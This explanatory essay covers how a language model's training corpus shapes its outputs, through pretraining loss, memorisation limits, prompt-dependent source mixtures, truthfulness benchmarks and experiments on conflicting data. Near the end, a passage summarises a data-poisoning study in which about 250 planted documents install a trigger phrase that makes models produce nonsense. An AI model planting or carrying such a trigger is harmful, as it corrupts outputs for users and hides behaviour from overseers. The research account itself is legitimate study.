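# Why a language model's training data does not determine its outputs

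## How documents become a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. Developers collect a corpus, a very large collection of documents, and adjust the program until it predicts those documents well; they do not write facts into it by hand. They measure the corpus in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on the use of such models in physics, gives the usual range as 100 billion to 100 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text for the Olmo 3 family of models, whose makers released all of the training data.

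A language model often repeats what its training documents contain, but it can also contradict one of them or produce a statement that appears in none of them. We can see why by following a single sentence through pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the text of those documents.

### One sentence in training

Suppose a travel blog in the training data contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney," although the capital is Canberra. A tokenizer first splits the sentence into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, typically of around a hundred thousand entries. Common words are usually single tokens, while rare words are split into several. For simplicity, this example treats each word as one token. The first word of a document has no earlier text from which to predict it, so developers can put a start marker before it, as *Principles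 and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains.

The model itself consists of a fixed recipe for calculation and a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters: 7 billion or 32 billion of them in Olmo 3. The weights start out random, which makes the first predictions useless. At each position in the text the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the training software looks up the probability of the token that really came next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. For a document with tokens $x_1$ to $x_T$, the loss is the sum

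$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and the vertical bar means "given". Here are some invented numbers for the last three words of the blog's sentence, with natural logarithms:

| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of | Australia | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| The capital of Australia | is | 0.80 | 0.22 |
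| The capital of Australia is | Sydney | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The three losses add up to 4.61. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.01, whose negative logarithm is also 4.61, so the loss of a passage measures how probable the model made the whole passage. Training code usually divides the sum by the number of tokens, as *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) notes, which gives 1.54 here.

At every position, the model gets the real text so far, whatever its own best guess was. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call this teacher forcing in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook. Even if the model gave Canberra a probability of 0.60 in the last row, the text has Sydney, so the model makes its next prediction from the text with Sydney in it.

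The software then works out, for each weight, whether a small increase or decrease would lower the loss, and shifts the weight slightly in that direction. The blog's sentence raises the probability of Sydney after those words. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, those of other candidates fall a little, probably including Canberra's. But the smaller Olmo 3 model processes 4 million tokens per update and the larger one 8 million, so the blog's handful of tokens is only a tiny part of what determines each shift. Pretraining repeats this step hundreds of thousands of times or more.

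### What remains of the document

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a model retains from reading a passage. The researchers inserted invented passages, including one about a government of Mars under a leader named Zorgon, into the training batches of partly trained models from an earlier Olmo generation. After each update, they checked the log probability the model assigned to key phrases from the passages. It rose sharply soon after the model trained on a passage, then fell as training continued on other text. When they inserted a passage ten times, a hundred updates apart, the small gains accumulated. Exact copies produced a bigger rise than paraphrases but also faster forgetting, and by the end the two had reached a similar level.

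Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, made a stricter comparison. They trained 32 small models from scratch, some with and some without one 194-token passage in one row of one batch. The models learned the passage from that single exposure, but it came at step 200 of 9,536, and the effect decayed as training continued on later text. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) found that a single exposure can still leave a measurable effect. In experiments on OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, it compared 4,832 pairs of documents in which one had been included in training once and the other had not. The average gain was 0.0221 per token, in the same logarithmic units as the table above, and the document from training had the higher gain in 85.4% of pairs. A gain of that size would raise the probability of Sydney from 0.25 to about 0.256, which is hard to notice in any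 one answer even though it is easy to detect across thousands of documents.

So the model does not keep the blog post as a record, with an author and a date, that it could look up later. It would not have room to store all its training documents that way. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn and can only be memorised, and found that the models could store at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, their example of a modern model, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, would have about one bit of storage for every 520 tokens. The models they measured were smaller, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, but the training data exceeds the storage by so much that even a large error in the estimate would hardly affect the conclusion. On ordinary text, they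 found that models memorise particular documents until they reach capacity, then shift towards learning patterns that apply to many documents. Models still memorise some passages word for word, which affects what an output can reveal about its sources.

The loss compares the model's prediction with the text and has no term for whether the text is true. An update on a blog post that calls Sydney the capital of Australia makes "Sydney" more likely, just as an update on an encyclopedia article makes "Canberra" more likely. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi et al., 2023) describes ordinary pretraining as imitation of internet text, including its falsehoods and buggy code, and tests labelling text as good or bad as a remedy. Still, where most documents have a fact right, a model that predicts them well will mostly have it right too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*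 (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) proves that the statistical aim of pretraining would lead to some false outputs even if the training data contained no errors.

### Overall and conditional probability

What predictions would give the lowest possible loss? For a model with no limits on what it can represent, Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, gives a simple answer, which is to count:

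$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{\text{times the corpus has the text so far, then this token}}{\text{times the corpus has the text so far}}$$

Say the corpus has the words "the capital of Australia is" 1,000 times, and that Canberra follows 936 times and Sydney 64 times. With nothing else to go on, the best prediction gives Sydney 6.4%. That is its overall probability, the share it has across the whole corpus. (Strictly, this figure already depends on the five words before it. "Overall" means averaged over everything that might come before those five words.)

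But most documents contain other text that helps predict the next token. Imagine that 50 of the 1,000 cases come after "Many people wrongly believe that", and that 45 of those 50 continue with Sydney. The other 950 cases then contain only 19 Sydneys. The best prediction for Sydney is therefore 90% after that phrase and 2% without it. These are conditional probabilities, the probability of a token given what came before it. The overall figure of 6.4% is wrong in both situations. A model that used it everywhere would have an average loss of about 0.24 on that one token, against 0.11 for a model that took the preceding words into account. Pretraining therefore strongly favours using context, so a claim can be rare in the corpus and still be very probable after certain text.

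Counting documents for and against a claim shows only how common each position is overall. Predicting a particular output requires knowing how likely each position is to follow the text the model will be given, so that text must be known too.

### From base model to answer

Midtraining follows pretraining and continues the same next-token prediction on a smaller, chosen set of documents. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the pretraining total, including a good deal of mathematics, code, and question-and-answer text. The model was then trained further on long documents.

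These stages produce a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) describes giving the base version of Ministral 3, a small model from the French company Mistral, the prompt "List three causes of World War I." The model produced a fragment of a homework-help page, complete with user names, ID numbers and a date in November 2013, since the prompt could plausibly appear on such a page. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, first by training it on example answers and then by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that pass a check. How far post-training overrides what the model learned in pretraining is a separate question.

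The weights do not change when someone uses the finished model. The model starts from the user's prompt, usually preceded by a system prompt, which is a set of instructions from the operator that the user normally does not see. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one, most often by sampling, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. The software then adds the token to the text and repeats the process. An early draw therefore affects everything after it. For example, if the software draws "Sydney", the model computes the rest of the answer from a text that includes "Sydney".

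Operators can make the draw more or less random with a setting called temperature. Before the probabilities there are raw scores, one for each token, and the software divides these by the temperature $\tau$ before converting them:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the score of token $i$. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a four-word vocabulary, in which the next word after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44 and "that" with probability 0.08. At a temperature of 0.5, these probabilities become 0.59 and 0.02. At 0.1, the probability of "all" is 0.95. At 10, all four words have probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27. In the Australian example, a 6.4% probability for "Sydney" at temperature 1 falls to about 0.5% at temperature 0.5 and rises to about 21% at temperature 2, even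 though the documents, weights and prompt are the same.

Even without sampling and post-training, a model's predictions follow its corpus less closely than the counting formula suggests. Izzo compared the formula with the predictions of Pythia, a set of research models with a public corpus, on passages of many lengths and frequencies. The two agreed almost perfectly on 20% of the sample, mostly templates and stock code that the corpus repeats thousands or millions of times. But the words "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occur only once in the corpus, so the formula gives the word that followed them a probability of 1, while the largest Pythia model gave it almost none. The model's prediction is reasonable, since many other words could have followed. It is harder to explain why the models also differ greatly from the formula on some phrases that occur more than 10,000 times,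 chiefly those with many different continuations.

Deliberately changing the corpus also gives mixed results. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports experiments that added or removed documents relevant to a given fact. Adding them generally helped a model learn the fact and removing them hindered it, but models failed to learn some facts despite the extra documents and still learned others after the removal.

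## Why the prompt decides which source a model follows

The counting formula is of little use for most real prompts. People mostly type things that occur nowhere in the corpus word for word, so there is nothing to count, and the model still has to give every possible next token a probability. One way to think about these cases is to treat the corpus as a mixture of sources, and the prompt as a set of clues about which source the text comes from. A good predictor would continue an encyclopedia article the way encyclopedias go on, and a forum thread the way forums do. As a formula:

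$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid \text{prompt}) \; P(\text{answer} \mid s, \text{prompt})$$

The sum runs over the sources $s$. A source can be any group of documents that helps with prediction, such as forum posts, one author's writing or pages from before 2016. The term $P(\text{answer} \mid s, \text{prompt})$ is how often that source gives that answer after such a prompt. The other term, $P(s \mid \text{prompt})$, is the source posterior, the probability that a text beginning like this comes from source $s$. By Bayes' rule it depends on how common the source is and on how typical the prompt is of it:

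$$P(s \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{P(\text{prompt} \mid s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s'} P(\text{prompt} \mid s')\,P(s')}$$

Suppose 100 documents in a corpus answer the same question. Eighty are reference pages, which all give the answer X. The other 20 are forum posts, of which 15 give Y and 5 give X. Overall, 85% of the documents give X.

Suppose a prompt is written in a chatty style that 60% of the forum posts share, but only 5% of the reference pages. That style is 12 times as common in forum posts as in reference pages, so the prompt changes the odds of a reference page from 4:1 to 4:12, or 1:3. Counting the documents gives the same odds, since 4 reference pages and 12 forum posts have the chatty style. If the chatty posts give Y as often as the other posts do, 9 of the 12 give Y, so 9 of the 16 matching documents give Y.

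| Prompt | Reference page | Forum post | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clue to the source | 80% | 20% | 85% | 15% |
| Chatty style | 25% | 75% | 44% | 56% |
| Names a reference page | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In every row of the table, the model was trained on all 15 documents that give Y. Any prompt that is more than eight times likelier to appear in a forum post makes Y the more likely answer. At a temperature near zero, the software would then output Y almost every time, although only 15% of the documents give it.

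The formula is true for text in the corpus because it is the counting formula with the documents first sorted into groups. It is an open question whether a trained network also follows the formula on new prompts. A network could produce the same probabilities without an explicit list of sources if casual wording raised the scores of some tokens and formal wording raised the scores of others.

Published sources give two heights for Mount Bartle Frere, the highest mountain in Queensland. A 2016 GPS survey measured it at 1,611 metres, but some government websites still give the older figure of 1,622. OpenAI's online playground used to display token probabilities for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an older model. The model had learned both heights, and after "The height of Mount Bartle Frere, in metres, is 1," it gave "611" a probability of 75.29% and "622" a probability of 23.68%. OpenAI has not published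 the model's training data, so nobody outside the company can compare these probabilities with the share of documents that give each height.

The form of the request can also affect which figure a model gives. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 1,611 metres when a user asked about the mountain directly, but 1,622 when the user asked for a table of Australian states with their areas and highest elevations. Perhaps such tables mostly come from older pages, though this is a guess.

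### Evidence that accumulates

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of the mixture formula to explain how a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. If the prompt is "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. On this account, the examples show what kind of text this is (short biographies that go from name to nationality), and the model continues accordingly. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits Xie and colleagues with the first Bayesian explanation of in-context learning and lists several later papers that develop it.

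Each clue multiplies the odds, so a few clues can outweigh a large difference in how common the sources are. In the forum example, suppose that each chatty sentence is three times as likely in a forum post as in a reference page, independently of the others. One such sentence changes the odds in favor of a reference page from 4:1 to 4:3, two change them to 4:9, and five change them to 4:243. Xie and colleagues proved a result of this type for a simplified corpus. As the number of examples in the prompt grows, the prediction converges on the best one for the hidden source, provided that each example carries enough information to outweigh the distraction of seeing unrelated examples strung together, which rarely happens in ordinary documents.

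The researchers then tested the idea on an artificial corpus of 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens. Each document came from one of five hidden sources, and each source had its own rules for which token tends to follow which. The trained models were more accurate when prompts contained more and longer examples. Extra examples did not help when the corpus had only one source, or when it consisted of random sequences, even though these contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. So the models' ability to use the examples depended on how the corpus was divided into documents with consistent sources, which a list of the statements in it would not reveal.

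### Models of the people who write

In most corpora the sources are people, who disagree with one another but are fairly consistent within a single document. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates the consequences with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe a different set, and a third believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Andreas generated 10,000 short articles, each by a single author, and trained a small network on them without author labels.

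The network's articles contradicted one another, but each resembled the work of a particular type of author. About 31% fitted the first type, 33% the second, and the remaining 36% only the third. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, 89% of the propositions it generated belonged to that type.

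Andreas concludes that there is no reason to expect a model trained on such a corpus to hold one belief about a given proposition. Beliefs belong to the authors it imitates. The model's own output is also evidence of who the author is. Andreas imagines a model that has begun a sentence about the best evidence on rutabagas and happens to sample the word "sentient". To continue plausibly, it must predict what else someone who believes rutabagas are sentient would write, however rare such people are in the corpus.

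Some evidence of this comes from real text. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. A single unit tracked whether a review was favourable, and it predicted positive or negative ratings with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. But the attitude of a product review is a much simpler property than a writer's reliability.

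### Common misconceptions

If models imitate people, they should also imitate people's mistakes. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested GPT-3 and other models of the time on 817 questions they wrote, which some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied only "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. The questions were deliberately hard. When writing about half of them, the researchers discarded any that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right.

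The larger models were generally less truthful, as one would expect if they had learned the misconceptions better. To rule out a problem with the wording, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. The larger models did better on those versions.

The prompt also had a large effect. Andreas reports that GPT-3 answered about 38% of questions truthfully with a standard prompt, 58% with one that encouraged truthfulness, and under 20% with one containing conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. None of these prompts contained information about the test questions. Andreas takes this as evidence that the model could distinguish true answers from false ones, and that the prompt determined what kind of author it imitated.

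Lin and colleagues found that an encouraging prompt made a model's answers more truthful, but this does not show that the prompt brought out correct facts. They counted "No comment" as a truthful answer, and changing the prompt made no significant difference to the share of answers that were both true and informative, which was only 21% with the encouraging prompt. So the gain came mostly from answers that avoided the question.

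These results come from older models. *KatotohananQA* (Nery, Catignas and Tiam-Lee, 2025) tested seven newer models on a version of the benchmark in which the model chooses between one true and one false answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.85%, GPT-5 97.72% and Claude Sonnet 4 97.34%. Guessing would score 50% on this version, so these figures are not comparable with the 58% from 2021, when the models had to write their own answers.

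Multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA need careful interpretation. TurnTrout (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could get 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The two-answer version was a response to this problem, but Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, still got 68.9% on it from six surface features of the answers, such as length and the number of negations. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Surface features alone do not explain scores above 97%, but newer models may well have trained on the questions, which have been public since 2021.

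Larger models also no longer tend to do worse. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, an update by the benchmark's makers, reports that scores now seem to rise with size even among base models. Base models still score well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training accounts for part of the improvement. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) compared 14 families of models and found that truthfulness fell as reasoning improved among small models, but that the two rose together above a certain size, which varied by family. The mixture account allows for both trends. A better predictor can reproduce the misconceptions more accurately, but it should also be better at recognising a prompt that calls for a careful answer.

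The language of the prompt can also change the result. When Nery and colleagues asked the same questions in Filipino, the score of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, fell from 84.68% to 57.22%, while GPT-5's score did not change. A Filipino prompt makes a model more likely to draw on Filipino documents, which make up under 1% of Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers train on. But the score would also drop if the model were bad at Filipino, and the test cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

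### Truthful and untruthful personas

If a model learned only to imitate separate authors, it would be unclear how it could become truthful in general, because no author is an authority on everything. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that truthful authors share features, such as a formal style, and that a model learns to treat them as a group, which the paper calls a persona. A prompt that resembles the writing of truthful authors would then make true answers more likely, even on topics those authors rarely discuss.

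Their first test used Alpaca, a model with some training in following instructions, so the test does not isolate the effect of pretraining. They gave Alpaca the TruthfulQA questions and recorded its internal activations before it began to answer. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from those activations whether the answer would be truthful. The probe's weighted F1, a score that accounts for the uneven mix of true and false answers, was about 65%. That is better than guessing, but the question only partly determines whether the answer will be truthful.

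Next they trained Alpaca further on 80% of the questions, with either true or false answers, and tested it on the rest. An automatic grader produced these figures for the share of truthful answers, and human graders found a similar pattern:

| Further training | Truthful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 39.0% |
| True answers | 74.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% |
| Ordinary trivia (TriviaQA) | 24.4% |
| Ordinary search questions (MS MARCO) | 37.8% |

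The test questions were factually unrelated to the training questions, so the model could not have learned the answers from this training. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the training moved the model towards a truthful or untruthful persona that it already had. The model may instead have learned to answer "No", which they acknowledge is often correct on TruthfulQA. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers instead lowered it to 30.7%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

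An artificial test is more convincing because the researchers controlled the whole corpus. They trained small networks on equations, each beginning with a token that identified its author. Every operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, an operator might truly mean addition, so 3 and 2 give 5, while unreliable authors treated it as subtraction and wrote 1. Three authors used all four operators, and four others used only three. The researchers tested what the network would predict when one of these four used the remaining operator.

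In one version of the corpus, two of the three full-range authors were reliable on every operator and the third was unreliable on every operator. The network predicted that an author who had been reliable on three operators would be reliable on the fourth, and that an unreliable author would stay unreliable. In the other version, each full-range author was reliable on only two operators, with little overlap. The network predicted that even the most reliable of the four authors would get the fourth operator wrong, because the full-range author with the most similar record got it wrong. Both corpora contained true equations for the fourth operator, but only the first had a group of authors who were reliable on every operator.

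Probes also showed that the network with the consistent group had computed both answers before giving one. For the most reliable author, a probe recovered the true answer in 100% of cases and the false answer in 79%. The corresponding figures for the answer to an unrelated operation were 46% and 24%. The false answer was therefore still available inside the network when the author's identity favoured the true one. The task is harder for a large model, because real documents seldom identify their authors so clearly and real truthful authors do not agree on everything.

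### Where real models depart from the account

Xie and colleagues found several departures in their own artificial setting. Reordering four examples in a prompt changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, even though the examples were independent draws from one source and their order carried no information about it. In some cases a model did better with no examples than with a few. When the prompt came from a source absent from the corpus, extra examples did not help.

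The design of the network mattered too, although the theory covers only the corpus. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 12-layer transformer (the type of network behind today's chatbots) and an LSTM (an older type) predicted held-out documents about equally well, with losses of 1.33 and 1.35. On prompts with 64 examples, the transformer was right 81% of the time and the LSTM 96%. So two models can match the same corpus almost equally well and still respond differently to the same prompt.

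There is a more general test of whether a model reasons as the formula requires. Suppose a model has seen a series of coin tosses and gives heads a probability of 70%. If we draw the next toss from that prediction and add it to the series, the new probability of heads may be higher or lower, but its average over the possible draws should still be 70%, since the model has learned nothing from outside. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply expert judgement for statistical models, cites researchers who found evidence that language models violate this property and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

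Models can also imitate an author inconsistently. Andreas gave an OpenAI model from 2022 an opening in which the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother's death. In the model's continuation, the mother had always made it for the narrator as a child.

Some details in a prompt affect the answer without being evidence about the source. For the height of Mount Bartle Frere, GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, gave the current figure of 1,611 metres a probability of 99.3% and the old figure of 1,622 metres 0.7%. When the prompt began with "There is $1,622 in my bank account", the probability of the old figure rose to 67.9%, multiplying its odds by about 300. Numbers tend to recur within a document, which is some reason for a model trained on documents to predict 1,622 again, but a bank balance is not evidence of whether the writer has seen the 2016 survey. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answer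 to the same prompt was 1,611 metres, with a note that 1,622 was an older measurement.

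## When documents disagree, and when none has the answer

A prompt often gives no clue about which source to follow. If half of the relevant documents give one answer and half give another, the mixture formula gives each answer a probability of 50%, whichever is true. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether trained models split their probability this way or give the true answer a higher probability.

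### Equal numbers of right and wrong answers

Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice in the corpus, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version of the corpus, each incorrect solution contained a random error. In another, all the incorrect solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

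For each problem, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have written (12 on average for the random errors, and just one for the false rule). The measure was the correct solution's share of the total probability:

$$\text{share} = \frac{c}{c + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

Here $c$ is the probability the model gives to the correct solution, and $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the probabilities it gives to the $n$ wrong ones.

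A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its corpus would score exactly 50%, since the correct solution and one wrong solution each appear once and the other wrong solutions never appear. A score of 50% is therefore the null, showing no preference. The table also gives results for a simpler pairwise test, which measures how often the model assigns a higher per-token probability to the correct solution than to the wrong one in the corpus.

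| Parameters | Random errors: share | Random errors: pairwise test | One false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solutions had a 59.0% share against random errors, a modest advantage. Against a single false rule, they had no advantage at any model size. The shares in the last column are slightly below 50% mainly because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to get more probability. Where both solutions had the same length, the averages were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

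Small models spread some probability over wrong solutions that appear nowhere in the corpus, so their low shares do not mean that they favoured errors. Krestnikov estimated this effect with a related corpus that contained no false rule. On that corpus, the correct solution got 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. On another corpus, with a different problem generator, the advantage over random errors was already visible at 12 million parameters (57.6%) and reached 59.4% at 86 million, so 86 million is not a general threshold.

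The pairwise test makes the effect look three to four times as large as the share does, and it shows an effect even where the share shows none. For example, if a corpus gives the right answer half the time and otherwise picks one of ten wrong answers at random, a model that matches these frequencies gives the right answer 50% of the time and each wrong answer 5%. The right answer wins every pairwise comparison, even though the model is wrong half the time. Krestnikov confirmed this by raising the number of false rules from one to two, with a random choice between them for each problem. The pairwise score rose from 47.0% to 79.1%, while the share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. An earlier version of the paper used that rise as its main evidence that models favour truth because true statements are easier to compress, a claim the current version withdraws.

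### Predictable errors

Krestnikov then varied how predictable the wrong answers were. In one version, each wrong answer was the correct product plus one of ten fixed offsets. The last digit of one number in the problem determined the offset, which is a pattern a model can learn. In other versions, the offset depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, or the program picked the wrong answer at random. Krestnikov scored every version against the same kind of list, with about 17 possible wrong answers per problem.

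In models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer's share was 54.5% to 56.8% when the errors were random, and 43.1% to 44.7% when one digit determined them. When two or three digits determined them, which Krestnikov tested only in the two smallest of these models, the share was 47.6% to 49.2%. Errors that depended on every number in the problem also followed a fixed pattern, but the models failed to learn it, and the share stayed above 50%, much as it did with random errors.

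The figures below 50% do not show that the models gave the false pattern's answer more probability than the correct one. In the 474-million-parameter model, the correct answer still had 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the pattern produced. The rest of the shortfall came from other wrong answers on the list, so the models' predictions may just have been less certain on the arithmetic. The two corpora also contained different problems. The safer conclusion is that the correct answer loses its advantage when the model can learn to predict the errors.

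One false rule was an exception even to that. It altered only the first multiplication in each solution and left the remaining steps correct. Against this rule, the correct solution had a 55.6% share in the 86-million-parameter model, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the result.

Krestnikov tested ordinary prose by making false copies of 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, swapping names consistently so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of true and false paragraphs rated the true version of a new paragraph as more probable in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, which is no better than guessing. When the swaps were random, the figure was about 70%. A model could reach that figure without preferring truth, because a typical paragraph had eight names to swap and so an enormous number of possible false versions. A model that only matched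 frequencies would have favored the true version in nearly every pair. The consistent swaps are therefore the informative test, and they suggest that the mathematics result is not peculiar to mathematics. However, the Wikipedia models had at most 86 million parameters, and false claims on the real web are rarely as consistent with one another as these were.

Frequency matters a lot when the errors are consistent. When the false rule accounted for 60% of the solutions, the models rated the false version as more probable than the correct one in 72% of pairs. At 80%, they did so in 90% of pairs. The pairwise test is fair here because each solution has only one false version. Random errors need a larger majority to have the same effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that matched the frequencies would give the correct one a 20% share, but the model with 86 million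 parameters gave it 36.1%.

### Models that outperform their sources

Suppose 100 people answer a question. Twenty give the right answer, and the other 80 each give a different wrong answer. A model that matches these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 20% and each wrong answer 1%. At a temperature of 1, it is right 20% of the time. Lowering the temperature favors the most common answer, so the model is right 83% of the time at 0.5 and almost always right near zero.

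Now suppose that the 80 people all share one misconception. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the right answer falls from 20% to about 6%. The proportion of true documents and the temperature are the same in both cases.

Chess provides a real example of the first case. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 50 million parameters on the moves and results of games from Lichess, a free chess website, without giving them the rules or a picture of the board. They trained separate models on games between players rated at most 1000, 1300 and 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models both played at about 1500, well above any player in their training data.

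At a temperature of 1, the models did not outperform the best players they were trained on. Zhang and colleagues proved that under simple assumptions no model can, because a model that perfectly imitates an equal mixture of players has an average result equal to the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best player's. Lowering the temperature helped most in a small number of positions. A weak player may play reasonable moves for most of a game and then make a serious mistake, but different players make different mistakes, so the good move is often still the most common choice. On average, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move, and in some positions by more than 5.

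The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data was too uniform, and they found less variety in the moves of the stronger groups. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but players rated 1500 may share weaknesses that voting cannot remove. They also stress that the method only removes errors, and their experiments give no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the ability of human experts.

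Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the same idea on facts. They invented a large network of people, places and other entities, then simulated sources that described it with errors. With 100 sources, each right on 20% of the facts and wrong independently on the rest, a version of GPT-2 answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but close to 20% at a temperature of 1.

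People who know little about a subject often make the same mistakes, so it is optimistic to assume that their errors are independent. Abreu and colleagues found that a model can still do well if its sources write mostly about what they know. Some of their simulated sources knew only 1% of the facts, but the model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough such sources and each kept mainly to its own areas. Lawyers who know nothing about cryptography, for example, do little harm if they seldom write about it. The model's accuracy on a question depends on the share of correct answers among the documents that address it, which can be high even if every author is ignorant about most things.

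### A few planted documents

A majority of correct documents doesn't protect a model on a question those documents never address. An experiment by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, can be understood this way. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a small number of documents in the corpus in which a particular phrase came before meaningless text. They wanted the models to write nonsense after that phrase and behave normally otherwise.

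About 250 planted documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens. That much clean text need not dilute the effect, because if the clean documents never contain the phrase, they supply no competing examples of what follows it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which works against dilution too.

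The result therefore does not show that 250 documents could change a model's answer to a question that thousands of other documents answer correctly. Krestnikov's frequency results suggest that this would be much harder. Further training on clean text can also weaken the effect, as it slowly did in a related experiment where the phrase made a model switch from English to German.

### Statements found in no document

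A model can produce a true statement that none of its documents contains. Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that required two facts from different sources. For example, a question might ask for the birthplace of a person's spouse when one source names the spouse and another gives the spouse's birthplace. A model with 1 billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with about 20% for simple guessing strategies based on which names occur together. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60% correctly.

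Models also produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Misinformation in the training data is one cause of a model's false statements, but Kalai and Vempala (2023) argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a good predictor would invent facts even if every training document were true. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule could predict, such as a stranger's birthday or what someone had for lunch last Tuesday.

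The first is to estimate how much the corpus leaves out. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. If we treat any one statement as the last to arrive, it concerns a new person only if that person appears in none of the others, which is true of 200 statements. So we should expect about 20% of further birthday statements to concern people absent from the corpus. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing.

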